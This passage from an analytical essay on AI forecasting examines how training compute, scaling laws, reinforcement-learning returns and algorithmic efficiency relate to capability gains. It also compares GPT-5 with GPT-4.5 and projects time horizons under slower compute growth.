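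Garfinkel argued that the data could just as well support the opposite conclusion. If compute had grown faster than people thought, they had overestimated both what each increase in compute achieves and how long the growth could last. Suppose someone in 2017 believed that the largest training runs had followed Moore's law since AlexNet, doubling every two years. They would have expected 2.5 doublings in 61 months, but OpenAI found about 18. Since the systems were equally capable either way, each doubling had achieved only about a seventh as much as that person believed. If compute growth fell back to Moore's law and nothing else drove progress, progress would slow to about a seventh of its earlier pace.

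Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people interpret similar data that way in other fields. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while progress on new drugs has only been steady. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, so the data are of little use for predicting future progress if that progress depends on the compute available to a typical talented researcher.

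He was right that the growth rate wouldn't last. His argument about returns is weaker because it relies on OpenAI's assumption that compute is one of the main drivers of progress. A slowdown in compute matters less the more progress comes from better algorithms. And even if each doubling of compute brings little improvement, a few more doublings might still be enough to reach human-level ability.

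### Brain-based thresholds

Garfinkel saw one way to defend the optimistic reading. Someone would have to estimate how much compute a system with human abilities needs, using evidence unrelated to recent returns on compute. They would then have to show that developers could reach that amount before compute stopped growing, and that little else would be needed to train such a system. OpenAI's finding would then be a reason to expect the system sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing.

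Carey had compared training runs with the human brain in July 2018. The median estimate he used for simulating a brain was 10^18 FLOP/s. Running the simulation for the eighteen years of a childhood takes

1,000 petaflop/s × 18 × 365 days = 6.6 million pfs-days, or 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

Estimates of the speed needed ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, which gives anything from 200 to 7 × 10^13 pfs-days.

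Carey also considered higher thresholds. AlphaGo Zero played about 2.5 million games before it became superhuman, which would take a person 285 years at an hour per game. Simulating a brain for that long, the Go threshold, would take about 100 million pfs-days. Simulating the evolution of all nervous systems would take at least 3 × 10^21 pfs-days. Carey guessed that AGI would need less compute than evolution did, since human designers supply most of the algorithm. He couldn't say whether it would need more or less than the Go threshold. General intelligence should take more examples than Go, but an AI system can start with existing knowledge, and simulating a brain may take far more computation than the brain itself uses.

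Ajeya Cotra made a more detailed argument of this kind in her 2020 draft report on biological anchors for the funder Open Philanthropy. She assumed a lower figure for the brain's computing speed, about 10^15 FLOP/s, which put a human upbringing at roughly 10^24 FLOP. She put evolution at roughly 10^41 FLOP. She gave most weight to estimates in between, which were based on the compute needed to train a neural network of about the brain's size with 2020 methods. She combined these with forecasts of algorithmic progress, chip prices and spending, and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for AI that would transform the economy.

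Training runs have passed several of these thresholds. AlphaGo Zero had already passed Carey's lowest figure for a childhood, and GPT-4 used about twenty times Cotra's figure for an upbringing. Grok 4's estimated 5.8 million pfs-days differs from Carey's median by less than the estimate's margin of error. Carey had expected the trend to reach that level by early 2022, but training runs did not reach it until July 2025.

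Reaching Carey's median made no visible difference to capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. Grok 4 scores 2.51 on it, the same as OpenAI's o3 at its high setting. Yet o3 took less than about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). This means o3 used at most about an eighth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

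This doesn't strictly refute Carey, who assumed an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person from similar data. But nobody can reliably measure how far today's algorithms fall short of that, so a brain-based threshold is of little use for predicting dates.

### Scaling laws

More direct evidence comes from experiments that vary compute and measure the result. For language models, the usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. It falls as a power of compute:

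L = E + a × C^(−α).

More compute can't reduce a language model's loss below a minimum, E, because text is never fully predictable. Each time compute C grows by a given factor, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a fixed percentage.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured exponent α of 0.093. The experiments in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* gave 0.154, with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With the lower exponent, doubling compute cuts the avoidable loss by 6 per cent, and halving that loss takes 1,700 times as much compute, or 4.6 years of fivefold annual growth. With the higher one, a doubling cuts it by 10 per cent, and halving it takes 90 times as much compute, or 2.8 years at the same growth rate. OpenAI was therefore right that returns are predictable, but they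 also diminish quickly.

Loss is only an indirect measure of useful skill, because it is an average over all tokens, and most of them are easy or irrelevant to any particular task. A model can reduce its loss by getting slightly better at common phrases, which won't help it prove a theorem. If it stops making a rare mistake halfway through long proofs, its average loss barely changes, but it becomes much better at mathematics. Training after pretraining can also make a model far more useful without lowering its pretraining loss.

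Test scores can also make steady progress look uneven. Ho and colleagues model a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty. They estimate that ten times as much compute raised capability by an average of 0.39 units across three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. On a test with an assumed steepness of 5, successive tenfold increases in compute could take a model's score from 2 per cent to 11, 47, 86 and finally 98 per cent. Someone who followed only that test would see slow progress, then a breakthrough and then stagnation, although capability had risen by the same amount each time.

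### Returns on reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs its own scaling law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to train language models, mainly on mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting level, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the researchers' best recipe. At that steepness, a run has made 80 per cent of its possible gain at twice C_mid, 94 per cent at four times and 99 per cent at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer changes the model, the data or the method.

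Such changes can raise the performance ceiling. In one experiment, calculating the network's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, though they slowed early progress, so methods that look best in small trials can do worse in large ones. A larger model also overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

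A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. But that doubling equals only about five months of growth at the current frontier rate, and the whole run used about a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated total. Khatri and colleagues also measured success mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested predictions on other kinds of problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They fitted both the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both fitted those 200 steps so well that they were often indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled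 off and followed the S-shaped curve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

Skill in one subject also didn't reliably carry over to others. After the same mathematics training, a Qwen model and a Gemma model both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

A higher success rate does not always mean that a model can solve more problems. In many cases, especially in mathematics, training made the first attempt more likely to succeed but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. Both rates rose on a planning task called BoxNet, where Qwen's first-attempt success went from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

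Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. In a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, but the original model might have found it with more attempts.

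### Algorithmic efficiency

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute image networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, mainly by running open-source versions. OpenAI's summary of its study reports that the compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost only 11-fold over the same period.

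Some efficiency gains were faster. The Transformer came three years after Seq2Seq and beat it at translation with 61 times less compute. AlphaZero came a year after AlphaGo Zero and reached the same level with 8 times less compute. Rerun came three months after OpenAI Five and needed 5 times less compute, but this figure is a poor guide to annual progress because part of the reduction came from starting with the final design.

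OpenAI warned that it had few data points, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment. The method also can't measure some of the most important advances. If a system does something that no earlier system could do at an affordable cost, there is no earlier compute figure to compare with its own.

Estimates for language models vary widely. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of models and found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The later study by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of sixfold a year, but anything from no improvement to 50-fold is possible. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, based on the length of software tasks that models can complete.

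Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the improvements overlapped, so the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for changes they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

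Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that save more compute at larger scale. Before the Transformer, language models commonly used LSTM networks. Switching to the Transformer cut the compute needed to reach a fairly high loss 7.9-fold, and cut it 29-fold for a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach. Extrapolating to a typical large compute budget of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformers in the experiments had only 29 million parameters.

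If this is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than those with large ones. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline architecture. As budgets grow, the efficiency advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs increases by 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over dense Transformers stays at a factor of two.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed |
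|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, compared with LSTMs | 2.1-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5-fold (95% interval 1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |

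### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third, effective compute grows 15-fold. If the compute needed falls to a sixth instead, effective compute grows 30-fold.

Differences in the rate of algorithmic progress compound quickly. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 1,600-fold in 61 months. If algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year, effective compute grew about 70,000-fold over that period. At threefold a year it grew 420,000-fold, and at sixfold, 14 million-fold. If some algorithmic gains appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

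Past trends alone can't show how much each factor contributed. According to Ho and colleagues, the most capable models have improved by 0.55 units a year. Let k be the capability gained each time the natural logarithm of compute rises by one, and r the yearly gain from algorithms. With training compute growing fivefold a year,

0.55 = k × (ln 5 + ln r).

This is one equation with two unknowns, k and the rate at which algorithms improved. If k is 0.12, algorithms improved about 20-fold a year. If k is 0.20, they improved threefold, and if it is 0.34, they hardly improved at all. All three values of k fit the past equally well because compute and algorithms both improved steadily over the same years. More years of the same growth wouldn't help separate them.

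Ho and colleagues estimated k within each Llama family because they needed a comparison in which one factor changes and the other doesn't. The three values range from 0.12 to 0.20, which is the main reason their range for algorithmic progress is so wide.

Comparisons between developers can also mislead because developers choose how much data to use. If those with better methods tend to train on less data, the statistics understate the effect of data and overstate the effect of algorithms. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) gives a first-pass estimate that this could overstate the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The factor applies to the logarithm of annual growth, so threefold progress a year would shrink to about 13 per cent.

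### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is a good test of whether the compute of a single training run predicts capability. Each earlier GPT model took roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pretraining compute needed to continue that pattern at about 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has published neither figure.

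On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65. The difference is about a year of progress at the frontier, yet OpenAI released the two models less than six months apart. GPT-4.5 used more training compute, so ranking the models by compute would have wrongly put it ahead.

GPT-4.5 still improved on GPT-4 about as much as its extra compute implied. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, matched or beat the trend. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a tenfold increase in compute should raise GPT-4's score from 1.60 to about 1.99, slightly below GPT-4.5's actual score.

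OpenAI improved GPT-5 mainly by doing more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, pretraining usually took 100 times as much compute as post-training, so tripling post-training compute raised the total by only 2 per cent. The methods behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance.

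Such cheap gains can't last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and each further tripling would be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

The compute used in a single training run is thus a poor guide to which of two models from the same year is better, but total compute may still matter. OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to nearly double in 2025, to about $9 billion, and experiments probably helped it find the methods that made GPT-5 better. If a larger model generated some of GPT-5's training data, including that model's compute in the count might reverse the compute comparison.

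Like GPT-5, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than about three times GPT-4's training compute. Ho and colleagues found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, whereas Garfinkel's reading implies that progress should have slowed. The size of this acceleration is uncertain, because their method also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI sees a similar difference on its own capability index, which has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

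Garfinkel wrongly forecast an early and disappointing slowdown, probably by giving too little weight to better algorithms and new ways of using compute. OpenAI's advice to prepare has held up better than the growth rate it was based on.

### Forecasts under slower compute growth

Slower growth in total research compute could still slow progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated by how much, using METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. At 50 per cent success, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

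In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Better algorithms come from experiments, which take compute, and new ideas may get harder to find over time. After a short adjustment, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth in experimental compute. If developers also keep the split between experiments and training constant,

growth in time horizon = c × growth in research compute,

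where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth in compute therefore halves the growth in the time horizon. If compute growth slowed from fivefold to threefold a year, the logarithmic rate would fall by 32 per cent, and a seven-month doubling time would become about ten months.

The researchers projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the past trend. At 80 per cent success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

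The forecast assumes that compute, not labour, limits research on algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more chips. If the forecast included human researchers, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

The model also requires each tenfold increase in training compute to multiply the time horizon by the same factor at any scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members share a training method but differ in compute. The relationship roughly held over four orders of magnitude, though the gains got smaller at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon at 50 per cent success comes seven years late instead of two.

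Forecasts also depend on which past trend is extended. METR's data suggest that the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024, which would bring every milestone forward. Ho and colleagues extend their own capability trend without any slowdown and project a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028 (95 per cent interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks). On the seven-month trend, the horizon doesn't reach even one month until 2029.
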